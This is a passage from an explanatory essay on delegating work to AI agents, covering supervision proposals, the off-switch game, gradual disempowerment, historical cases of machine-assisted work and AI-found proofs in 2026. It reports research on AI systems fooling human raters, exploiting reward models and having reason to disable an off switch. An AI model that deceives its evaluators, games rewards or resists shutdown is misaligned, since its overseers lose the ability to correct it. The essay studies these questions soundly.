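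Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also compares performance at the task, so it has little bearing on a buyer who cares more about a rare disaster than about average results. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of such disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

### Delegates without goals of their own

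In 2022, Jaan Tallinn and Richard Ngo's *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* proposed a middle course between a tool and a machine that pursues its own aims. AI delegates would make and carry out decisions on request but have no lasting goals outside the task. Tallinn had debated tool AI with Karnofsky in 2011. He and Ngo argue that a tool's fixed interface is too narrow for general intelligence, and that someone who wants an AI system to run a company can't specify every step in advance.

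Tallinn and Ngo's delegate follows a "principle of deference": it does not act when its principal has explicitly told it not to, even if it calculates that she has misjudged her own interests. It may still refuse an illegal or unethical order. Deference limits how much the delegate can help. If the plumber's delegate comes across cheaper insurance for her van while doing her taxes, it doesn't switch her policy, and it doesn't prevent her from making a series of bad choices. Tallinn and Ngo regard these limits as advantages, because a clear boundary makes it harder to slide into full autonomy by accident.

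They propose that users help train the delegates by reporting when one misunderstood an instruction or acted without one. Developers would penalise actions outside the task even when the user was pleased with the result. This suits people who delegate to extend their reach. The plumber can't judge a treaty claim, but if she finds out that a delegate changed her insurance, she can tell that she never asked for it.

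It is hard to know what training has instilled in an agent. Tallinn and Ngo imagine a virtual world full of traps, in which developers reward an agent for following instructions. The agent learns to avoid the traps, since a trapped agent can't finish its task. But it would earn nearly the same reward if it valued survival for its own sake. Developers could separate the two motives by sometimes instructing it to walk into a trap, but in richer settings they can't anticipate every such confusion.

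Tallinn and Ngo admit that human evaluation will not be enough in the long run. Experts in chess and Go already struggle to tell an AI system's blunders from its brilliant moves, and some systems act too fast for people to follow, as trading programs did in the 2010 Flash Crash. Systems can also learn to fool the people judging them. In one experiment, people rewarded a simulated robot for grasping a ball, and the robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. Even if people penalise the tricks they notice, systems are still rewarded for any that go undetected.

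As a remedy, Tallinn and Ngo propose having AI systems help with the supervision. A "reward model", for example, learns to imitate human ratings and can then rate far more behaviour than people could. In experiments, however, when people stopped supplying new ratings, the agents eventually found bad behaviour that the reward model scored highly. Tallinn and Ngo also discuss having AI systems supervise one another, including through debates that a human judges, but they describe this as still speculative. Their middle course therefore depends on a method of supervision that did not exist when they wrote.

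### Machines that only predict

Companies have largely done what Gwern expected. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues observe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the leading ones are focusing on agents that can plan and act across almost every human task. They propose an alternative called Scientist AI, which explains observations and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals. It would help human scientists, help build stronger AI safely, and act as a guardrail that blocks an agent's proposed action if it is too likely to cause harm.

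This sounds like Karnofsky's tool, but by 2025 its defenders had a new problem to solve. Gwern had thought it mostly theoretical that a tool might contain something like an agent, until GPT-3 learned to imitate agents just by predicting text. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to prevent this in two ways:

- The training data separates claims from facts. If a web page states that a drug is safe, the data records that someone made the claim, and the system must estimate whether it is true. A threat or a wish in the text likewise becomes something to explain, not something to copy.
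- Training never rewards an answer for what happens after the system gives it. The system therefore gains nothing by steering its readers, which was Armstrong's worry.

The guardrail compares the predicted chance of harm if the action goes ahead with the chance if it doesn't. It withholds the answer or blocks the action when the difference is too large.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because a disaster would require many coordinated errors. For illustration, if it took 20 underestimates of harm, and each happened independently one time in ten, all 20 would coincide once in a hundred billion billion cases. But a single gap in the data could produce all 20 at once. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it measures danger by what the system could have inferred from its data, not by what is true.

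The proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or larger agents that developers might build around the predictor. The method for separating claims from facts has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm yet. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that the project will run into the same alignment failures as agents do.

Even defenders of prediction expect to connect predictors to systems that act. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio helps to lead, describes agentic extensions as a current line of research. Separate code that people can audit would take the actions, and the predictor would check them. This answers part of Gwern's argument, because such a guardrail works at machine speed and needs no one's attention. People who can't judge the actions can also check the predictor's risk estimates. If it assigns a 1%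 risk to each of 10,000 actions, about 100 of them should turn out badly. But no one can run this test for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that the risks to people grow as they hand over more control. It opposes systems that can write and run their own code beyond set constraints, but accepts semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. That leaves open how much control is enough and who can exercise it.

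### Trusting a choice one cannot predict

In all these proposals, the difficulty is that the helper is supposed to be better at the job than the person supervising it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this robust delegation. In their account, an agent too limited to reach its goals builds a successor, which may be a tool, another agent or an improved version of itself. The successor has to be more capable than the agent to extend its reach, and it has to work without instructions for each step to save the agent's attention.

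The first agent decides what its successor will be like, but the successor is far more intelligent, so each has a kind of power. The first agent must judge whether to trust something it can't fully understand, while the successor must respect the goals of an agent that looks confused to it. Demski and Garrabrant compare the successor's task to helping a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may want things that make no sense, and a clever adult can get it to say that it wants almost anything. So even a successor with no malice may not know what it would mean to help the first agent.

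Vingean reflection is the problem of trusting a choice that one can't predict. Someone playing a strong chess program can be almost certain she will lose, although she can't predict its moves. If she could predict every move, she could play just as well herself. A good helper is likewise useful partly because its principal doesn't know in advance what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of driving to a new city. People plan the route but not each step, and trust their later selves to work out the rest.

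Standard decision theory cannot represent this kind of trust, because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of what she knows. If she knows that the helper will choose the best option, she must also know which option that is.

Proofs don't solve the problem either. Suppose an agent wants its successor to take any action that the successor can prove safe, and both use the same system of logic. To justify this, the agent would have to prove that every action that can be proved safe is safe. But by Löb's theorem, from 1955, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can already prove P. The agent could therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle.

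Trusting without any reason fails in another way, called the procrastination paradox. In this paradox, an agent must press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it reasons that it can rely on itself to press the button tomorrow, so it waits and never presses it. Existing solutions to these problems cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough result.

Real AI systems act without formal proofs, and people trust doctors and pilots without them. The obstacle shows only that one natural way to make trust rigorous fails. People rely instead on track records, which are weakest as evidence when a helper does something new.

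Trusting an agent is riskier still when it searches hard for the best result. Suppose the plumber's agent drafts 1,000 versions of her return, estimates how much tax each would save, and files the one with the highest estimate. The estimates contain errors, and the filed draft probably came first partly because of an error in its favour, such as a relief that doesn't apply.

Demski and Garrabrant discuss a partial remedy called "quantilization", in which the agent picks at random from the best few per cent of the options. If the 1,000 drafts overstate the saving by at most £10 on average, a random pick from the top tenth overstates it by at most £100 on average, and one from the top hundredth by at most £1,000. The guarantee therefore weakens as the agent becomes more selective. The plumber also needs to know the average error. She can't calculate it herself, but she could pay an accountant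 to check a random sample of the drafts.

### The off-switch game

People who can't tell in advance whether a helper will choose well may still want to be able to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would let them. The machine can take an action immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it. Its objective is to do what is best for her, but it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad for her.

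If the human always decides correctly, the machine loses nothing by waiting for her decision. She allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which also serves the machine's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the machine never gains by disabling its off switch. If it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad, it does strictly better by waiting.

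A simpler case, which is not in their paper, shows what happens when she makes mistakes. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. The human may veto it, but she judges wrongly at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. The two choices are then worth:

acting at once = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

deferring to her = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

Deferring to the human is better only if the human's error rate, e, is lower than 1 − p, the rate at which the machine's action would be bad.

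| Chance the action is good (p) | Her error rate (e) | Acting at once | Deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 9 | 8.5 |

A machine that is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6) does better by deferring to a person if she errs less than 40% of the time. At p = 0.95, she has to err less than 5% of the time. Someone who is right 90% of the time would therefore help the weaker machine a great deal but slightly hinder the stronger one.

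Both reasons for delegating make deferring less attractive. If she wants to save attention, each request uses attention worth k to her, so deferring is worthwhile only if 10(1 − p − e) > k. At p = 0.95, deferring to even a perfect judge adds just 0.5, so the machine shouldn't ask her if the attention needed to read the proposal is worth more than 0.5 to her. If she is extending her reach, her error rate, e, is high. Someone who can only guess has an e of 0.5, and at p = 0.6, deferring to her is worth 1, while acting at once is worth 2.

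The case is a little unfair to the human because it gives her the same error rate whatever the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she errs mostly when little is at stake. With one setting of their formula, she misjudges an action worth 1 or −1 about 45% of the time, but an action worth 10 or −10 only 12% of the time. That seems realistic for work she understands, but less so for the foreign flat, where a large mistake can look as harmless as a small one.

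They accept that a machine should sometimes refuse to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. Designers could make a machine defer more by making it less certain, but it would then be less useful, and the loss grows with the number of options it has. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when human judgement is imperfect, a machine must have some uncertainty to defer at all. This also holds in the simpler case, where a machine that is certain its action is right (p = 1) won't defer to a human who ever makes mistakes.

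The game has a serious gap, because p is the machine's own estimate, which can be wrong. Suppose the machine puts p at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6, and the human errs 10% of the time. The overconfident machine acts at once because its estimate gives an expected payoff of 9. It actually gets 2 on average, while deferring to the human would have brought 5.

The theorem also assumes that the machine's goal is to do what is best for the human, and that it is only uncertain what that is, but a machine may have a different goal. If an agent's goal is the largest possible tax refund, legal or not, the plumber's veto is only an obstacle. The game shows why a machine with the right goal would accept correction, but it doesn't show how to give a machine that goal.

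*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when a human and a machine each see only part of the situation, the machine may have reason to disable its off switch, even if the two share a goal and the human is perfectly rational. Suppose the plumber's agent has read a genuine letter from the tax office about a new bank account. The plumber hasn't seen the letter, so a payment to the unfamiliar account looks like fraud, and she sensibly blocks it. The agent could show her the letter, but showing her everything it reads would use up the attention it was meant to save.

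Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the machine in their game can learn about the human's wishes only from her decision. If it could learn about them in other ways, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

### Fitting autonomy to the task

In the off-switch game, the machine decides whether to defer. In practice, the principal can often settle this beforehand, for example by not giving the agent the password it needs to submit the return. Tomašev and colleagues suggest considering the task as well as the agent. Besides verifiability, they stress reversibility, or how far a task's effects can be undone. An agent can draft an email under light control, but sending it, making a trade or deleting a database calls for much stricter limits.

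The plumber could apply the two tests to each task. Sorting receipts is easy to check and redo, so the agent can do it alone. A large payment is easy to check but hard to get back, so the agent should ask first. Tax advice on the foreign flat is hard to check but does no harm until she acts on it, so the agent can write it for an accountant to read before she files. The agent shouldn't send a letter that would commit her to a legal position she doesn't understand. This takes far less attention than 200 approvals, and she doesn't have to judge a treaty.

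When a task is hard to check, Tomašev and colleagues recommend "contract-first decomposition", which means splitting the task until someone or something can verify each piece, and delegating only then. This works well for a program that developers can divide into parts with automatic tests, but less well for the tax treaty. The agent can separate the sums from the legal question, but it can't split the judgement of whether the relief applies. The whole can also be wrong when each part is sound, as when two correct claims together break a rule that neither breaks alone.

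They also worry about chains of delegation, in which one agent hands work to a second and the second to a third. If each agent carries out any request that no rule forbids, a small misunderstanding passes down the chain unquestioned. They want agents to stop and question requests that are permitted but ambiguous in context, and to bring in a human if necessary. But every such question takes someone's attention. They think human experts are likely to be a bottleneck, and that it is crucial to find out how many agents one person can reliably oversee.

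### When many sensible delegations add up

A principal could follow all this advice and still contribute to a bad result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without a machine rebellion or a sudden jump in what machines can do.

According to one argument, economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems need human work. A consumer can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because she earns money from her own work. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. If AI systems replace human labour, wages shrink, strikes become less effective, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less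 reason to listen to its citizens.

Competition pushes companies to reduce human oversight. A company that keeps strict oversight is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, so it loses customers or gives up the oversight. This applies Gwern's argument about tools to a whole economy. Kulveit and colleagues add that people will stop training for jobs they expect AI to take over, which would leave fewer people able to check the machines. Aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes doesn't solve the problem, because each owner may have a good reason to delegate.

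In the milder of the two outcomes they describe, people remain rich, perhaps through investments or government payments, but lose their say over the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms behind such scenarios, including this one, and identifies their shared assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. If people responded to early losses by slowing or restricting AI, the process might stop halfway. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion against such a response. That is plausible, but some companies would gain from rules that slowed their rivals.

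Competition also depends on the rules. If a law required every bank in a country to have a person approve large loans, no bank would lose business to a domestic rival by doing so, although the law wouldn't bind foreign competitors. Tallinn and Ngo cite the view that AI races are partly self-fulfilling, since people race because they expect others to. The pressure therefore seems less fixed than Kulveit and colleagues imply.

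Pensioners are a possible counterexample to the claim that influence depends on work. Most have stopped working, yet they keep their incomes and are a powerful group of voters. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's labour. No one has seen a modern state that doesn't, so there is no direct evidence for the later stages of their argument. The early stages are easier to observe, because a long fall in labour's share of income would be one of the first signs.

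## Historical cases of work no person could do by hand

Long before AI agents existed, mathematicians, pilots and traders relied on machines for work that was too long or too fast for anyone to do unaided. In 2026, AI systems also began to find proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. How people came to trust the results depended on why they couldn't do the work themselves, and there were failures in every field.

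### Proofs too long to check by hand

In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are always enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Kempe's argument was short enough for any specialist to read, so human checking was fallible before anyone used a computer on the problem.

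Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. It must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a fixed list. For each arrangement, a four-colouring of a certain smaller map guarantees a four-colouring of the whole map. The smaller map must have a four-colouring, since it is smaller than the smallest map that needs five colours. The whole map therefore has one too, which contradicts the supposition.

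The published list had nearly 1,500 arrangements, and checking them took more than 1,000 hours of computer time. The largest arrangements have a ring of 14 regions around them, which has 199,291 essentially different colourings. Each step in the check is easy, but someone who dealt with one colouring a minute, eight hours a day, would need over a year for just one of these arrangements.

The best-known mistake in Appel and Haken's proof was in the part they did by hand, the argument that their list of arrangements was complete, although many mathematicians distrusted the computer. Ulrich Schmidt, a student who had checked about 40% of that part, found the error in 1981, and Appel and Haken repaired it. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify the proof and gave up. They checked the result by writing a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, using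 a computer for most of the work.

The proof of the Kepler conjecture was even harder for people to check. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space, the density of a grocer's pile of oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales, working with Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. It required solving around 100,000 optimisation problems. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who reported after four years that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations.

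The journal published the proof anyway, in 2005. Hales had already started a project to write out the entire argument in a form that a computer could check line by line. He expected it to take 20 years, but with a large team he finished in 2014.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and tests whether each step follows, by fixed rules, from earlier steps and a short list of axioms. The program doesn't need to be able to find the proof, and its result doesn't depend on whether the proof came from a professor or an unreliable AI system.

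People still have to trust the checker, but the part they must trust can be small. The core of HOL Light, the main system Hales's team used, is a few hundred lines long, so an expert can read all of it. In 2005, Georges Gonthier used Coq, another checker, to formally prove the four-colour theorem. Someone who doubts one checker can run the proof through a second that other people wrote.

The guarantee covers the formal statement, which may not be what its author had in mind. For example, a checker will accept a formal proof that every prime number divisible by four is larger than a million, because there are no such primes and so no exceptions. In research, a slightly wrong definition deep in the text can have the same effect and be much harder to spot. So a person who understands the subject has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. For the four-colour theorem, that means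 reading the definitions of a map, a region and a border, which is far less work than reading the proof.

A proof checker also doesn't show why a theorem is true. After 1976, some mathematicians complained that Appel and Haken had settled the four-color problem without explaining the result, and formal verification didn't address that complaint.

For decades the main obstacle to using proof checkers was labour. In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week. The work remained excruciatingly tedious until very recently, according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026).

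### Aircraft that no pilot could fly unaided

The Grumman X-29, an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings, first flew in 1984. Its designers accepted extreme instability in exchange for agility and lower drag. At worst, a disturbance in pitch doubled in about 0.15 seconds. Even a quick pilot takes around 0.3 seconds to react, and a one-degree error would grow to four degrees in that time and to sixteen degrees after 0.6 seconds.

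Three digital computers corrected the aircraft's control surfaces 40 times a second, so they could make about six corrections before a disturbance doubled. The pilot decided where to go but could not review the corrections, and switching off all three computers in flight would have destroyed the aircraft.

People therefore had to check the computers before take-off. Engineers simulated failures, and test pilots extended the range of speeds and manoeuvres step by step. Each of the three digital computers also had an analogue backup. If each computer had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given flight, and the failures were independent, all three would fail on only one flight in a billion.

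That sum leaves out mistakes that all three computers share. The X-29 measured its airspeed with a probe on the nose and two on the sides. The computers used the nose probe as long as it agreed with the others to within a wide margin. After 162 flights, engineers discovered in simulation that if the nose probe failed at low speed and read zero, it would still be within the margin. All three computers would then have acted on the false reading, because they followed the same rule, and the aircraft would have gone out of control.

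The two X-29s made more than 400 flights without a crash, but a prototype of Sweden's Gripen, another unstable fighter, crashed on landing in 1989 because of its control software. In 1993 another Gripen crashed at a display over Stockholm after the pilot moved the stick faster than the control surfaces could follow. Its makers had known that large, rapid stick movements could cause this, but had thought it too unlikely to warn pilots about.

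Regulators expect airliner systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years of continuous flight to log that many hours, so manufacturers cannot demonstrate this rate through test flights. Certifiers instead examine the design, the analysis of possible failures, and how engineers wrote and tested the software.

This makes the assumptions in the analysis very important. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Pilots can fly a 737 MAX by hand, unlike an X-29, but the certifiers' task was similar, because any flaw they miss is present in every aircraft of that type.

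### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss and closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The SEC regulates American stock markets and the CFTC regulates futures, which are contracts to trade something later at a price agreed now. Their staffs published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days after the crash, and the final report took nearly five months.

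According to that report, a large investor wanted to protect itself against a fall in share prices by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) puts their value at $4.1 billion. The trader gave the job to an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology explained in *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The report reconstructs what followed, in New York time:

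| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange automatically pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
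| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The investor could have sold more slowly. Within the previous year, it had sold the same number of contracts over more than five hours, using manual trading and several algorithms. Delegating the sale in May therefore mostly saved attention. But the algorithm was trading with other machines, and no person could follow what they did together in those fourteen seconds.

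Linking sales to volume caused a feedback loop. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If they then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, the algorithm sells 4,500, even though there are no more real buyers than before. The regulators' staff concluded that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb a large order.

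The five-second pause worked in the futures market because it stopped everyone at once and gave buyers time to return. Pauses worked much less well for individual shares. Many trading firms' systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that people could decide what to do, and some firms then withdrew. This caution made sense for each firm, but without their orders to buy and sell, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000, placeholder prices that dealers had never expected anyone to accept. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

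Regulators responded mainly with limits that act before a person could:

- From June 2010, exchanges paused trading for five minutes in a large company's shares if the price moved 10% within five minutes. A later system also blocked trades outside a moving price band.
- The SEC banned the placeholder quotes and required brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange.
- In 2012 the SEC approved lower thresholds for halting the whole market. The fall in 2010 had not been large enough to trigger the old ones.

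These rules didn't prevent every accident. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $400 million in 45 minutes. On 24 August 2015, the new limits triggered nearly 1,300 halts in individual shares and funds, which made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares. In March 2020, however, the market-wide halts took effect four times, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time.

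People still disagree about the cause of the Flash Crash. The futures exchange objected that the big seller accounted for only a small part of the trading. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader whom the official report had not mentioned, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation the next year. An exchange doesn't need to know the cause of a fall in price to stop it from going further.

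### AI mathematics in 2026

A Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies. Since 1965 the standard method has needed roughly N log N operations for N samples, and nobody knew whether that was the minimum. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a proof, found by an AI model, that the minimum is about N times the square root of log N. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the proof shows both that circuits this small exist and that none can be substantially smaller.

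The theorem matters for theory, but its practical gain is small. Maier calculates that with a million samples, the logarithmic factor falls from about 20 to about 4.5, which reduces the arithmetic by a factor of at most four or five. Medical scanners will keep using the old method, because the theorem counts only arithmetic steps and not the movement of data.

Here the model supplied the main idea as well as the labour, whereas people supplied the main idea for the proof of the four-colour theorem and used a computer for the labour. Mathematicians can read the 41-page paper, but none of them had found the proof in six decades. Finding it took a scarce kind of insight that a checker doesn't need.

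OpenAI published the proof in Lean, now a widely used language and checker for formal mathematics, along with a short, readable statement of what it proves. According to Maier, the statement matches the paper. A blogger called Ikesan then checked the proof, which did not require the ability to discover the theorem. Within a day, he had rebuilt it on a personal computer, which took about four hours, and found no unfinished steps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. He also changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, and the comparison program correctly rejected the altered version.

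The formal proof leaves out parts of the paper, such as a consequence for multiplying polynomials. A result from the same day on multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, has a more interesting gap. OpenAI proved that the minimum work needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n to the power 9/4. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) points out that the paper allows circuits that divide but the Lean version covers only circuits that don't, a difference readers would miss if they read only that a computer had checked the result.

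A formal proof can differ from the argument in the paper published with it. In September OpenAI published a 166-page solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a formal proof in Lean. At a week a page, people would have needed more than three years to formalise the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written argument, Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. The theorem is secure, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn why it holds may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

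Unchecked proofs have been less reliable. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, and about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day later the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two had built on it, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). All three came from a group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The withdrawal rate is low, but it counts only mistakes found within a day.

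Reading so much new mathematics is itself a problem. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, found seven of them relevant, and noted that only one had a formal proof. A list of the summaries alone runs to about 40 pages. Mathematicians are like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded manager. Unlike the manager, they can now use a checker to find out which proofs are sound, but they still have to find out which ones matter.

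Even the company can miss an important result. As an intermediate step, the paper on matrix multiplication uses a lower bound on the size of circuits that test whether a list contains duplicates, a kind of bound researchers had sought since the early 1970s. OpenAI did not announce it, and two outside computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it while reading the preprint, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. The formal proof had stated the bound for a related kind of network, and someone had to see that the connection to ordinary circuits was worth making. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes a further formal proof that extends the bound to those circuits.

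### The dispute over understanding

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, declared that AI companies' race to solve famous problems was harming their subject. Their statement, published by Tao (2026) as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can solve major problems but argues that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous solution used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then simplified in talks and papers until a student could learn them from a textbook. If machines produce solutions faster than people can do this, solutions will accumulate without the ideas behind them spreading.

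In the Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, says that being dropped on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it. The comparison fits students especially well, since their supervisors often choose problems to develop their skills.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and instead discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which later helped him understand polynomials. But he objects to treating understanding as the only proper goal. Some mathematicians want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, and he doesn't think that temperament is wrong.

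*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains two criticisms. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always used theorems they haven't fully digested. For instance, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, which no single person can absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish.

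Nguyen is right that nobody needs to understand every theorem they use. But while no mathematician could absorb the whole classification, each part of it had people who understood it, and a new machine proof may at first have none. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson assumes that proofs from the leading companies are correct unless he hears otherwise, but in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) he expects that people may need years to understand them.

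So the declaration is more about what mathematicians were trying to delegate than whether they can trust the answers. An engineer who needs to know whether a formula is true loses nothing by delegating the proof, but a mathematician who wanted to know why it is true still has most of the work to do, much as Vallor argued about the labour of understanding. An AI system can help by explaining the proof, but a proof checker can't test whether the reader has understood the explanation.

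### Testing afterwards or setting limits beforehand

In these cases, people kept oversight where they could test the result or limit the system in advance. Mathematicians could take their time testing a finished proof, and a mistake did little harm until somebody relied on it. Pilots and exchanges didn't have that time, so engineers and regulators had to decide beforehand what the machines could do and what would happen when they failed. The limits on trading came only after an accident had shown where they were needed.

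Four cases can show that this kind of oversight is possible, but not how often it succeeds. They are famous and well documented partly because people eventually worked out what had happened, so the selection leaves out delegated work that went wrong without anyone noticing. The cases also had unusually clear standards, such as whether a proof is valid, whether an aircraft stays in the air, and what the price on an exchange is each second.

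Many tasks are harder to check. For example, no checker can certify an agent's advice on the treaty that covers the plumber's foreign flat. The aircraft and the stock market also had full-time engineers and regulators who could study each failure for months. A person who delegates alone has only her own attention and may not know of a failure.

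## Experiments on when people hand work over

The historical cases show what people gave to machines, but rarely why people who had a choice decided as they did. Psychologists study such choices by giving people a small task and an optional aid, then changing one circumstance at a time. Formal models can predict when handing work over should be worthwhile, and surveys record what workers say they want to hand over. In an experiment, researchers can see what people actually choose and calculate what they lost by that choice.

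Many of these experiments concern cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert, in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), define it as using physical action to change a task so that it demands less thought, such as setting a phone alarm for an appointment or tilting one's head to look at a crooked picture. They explain offloading mainly by metacognition, people's judgement of their own minds. On this account, someone sets an alarm because she expects to forget.

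### Reminders at a price

Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, used a computer task in which participants give up points to use reminders. Participants drag numbered circles, in order, to the bottom of a box. Now and then a new circle appears in colour for two seconds before turning yellow like the rest. If circle 7 appears in blue, the participant must drag it to the blue edge on the left when its turn comes. She can memorise this or immediately move the circle next to the left edge as a reminder, much as people leave a parcel by the front door.

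She earns 10 points for each of these special circles she gets right from memory, but only 2 to 9 if she uses reminders, depending on the round. Suppose she gets 60% right from memory and all of them right with reminders. She then averages 6 points per circle from memory, so she should use reminders when they earn her more than 6 and rely on memory when they earn her less.

In the first experiment, 164 people did the task online, and those who scored in the top half earned an extra £1. Before starting, half of the participants did five practice rounds in which they predicted their score and then learned how far off they were. The others did the same practice without predictions or feedback.

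| | Practice only | Predictions and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from memory that people predicted | 47% | 59% |
| Actual accuracy from memory | 65% | 70% |
| Accuracy with reminders | 97% | 97% |
| Points above which reminders paid | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Points at which people switched to reminders | 5.1 | 6.3 |

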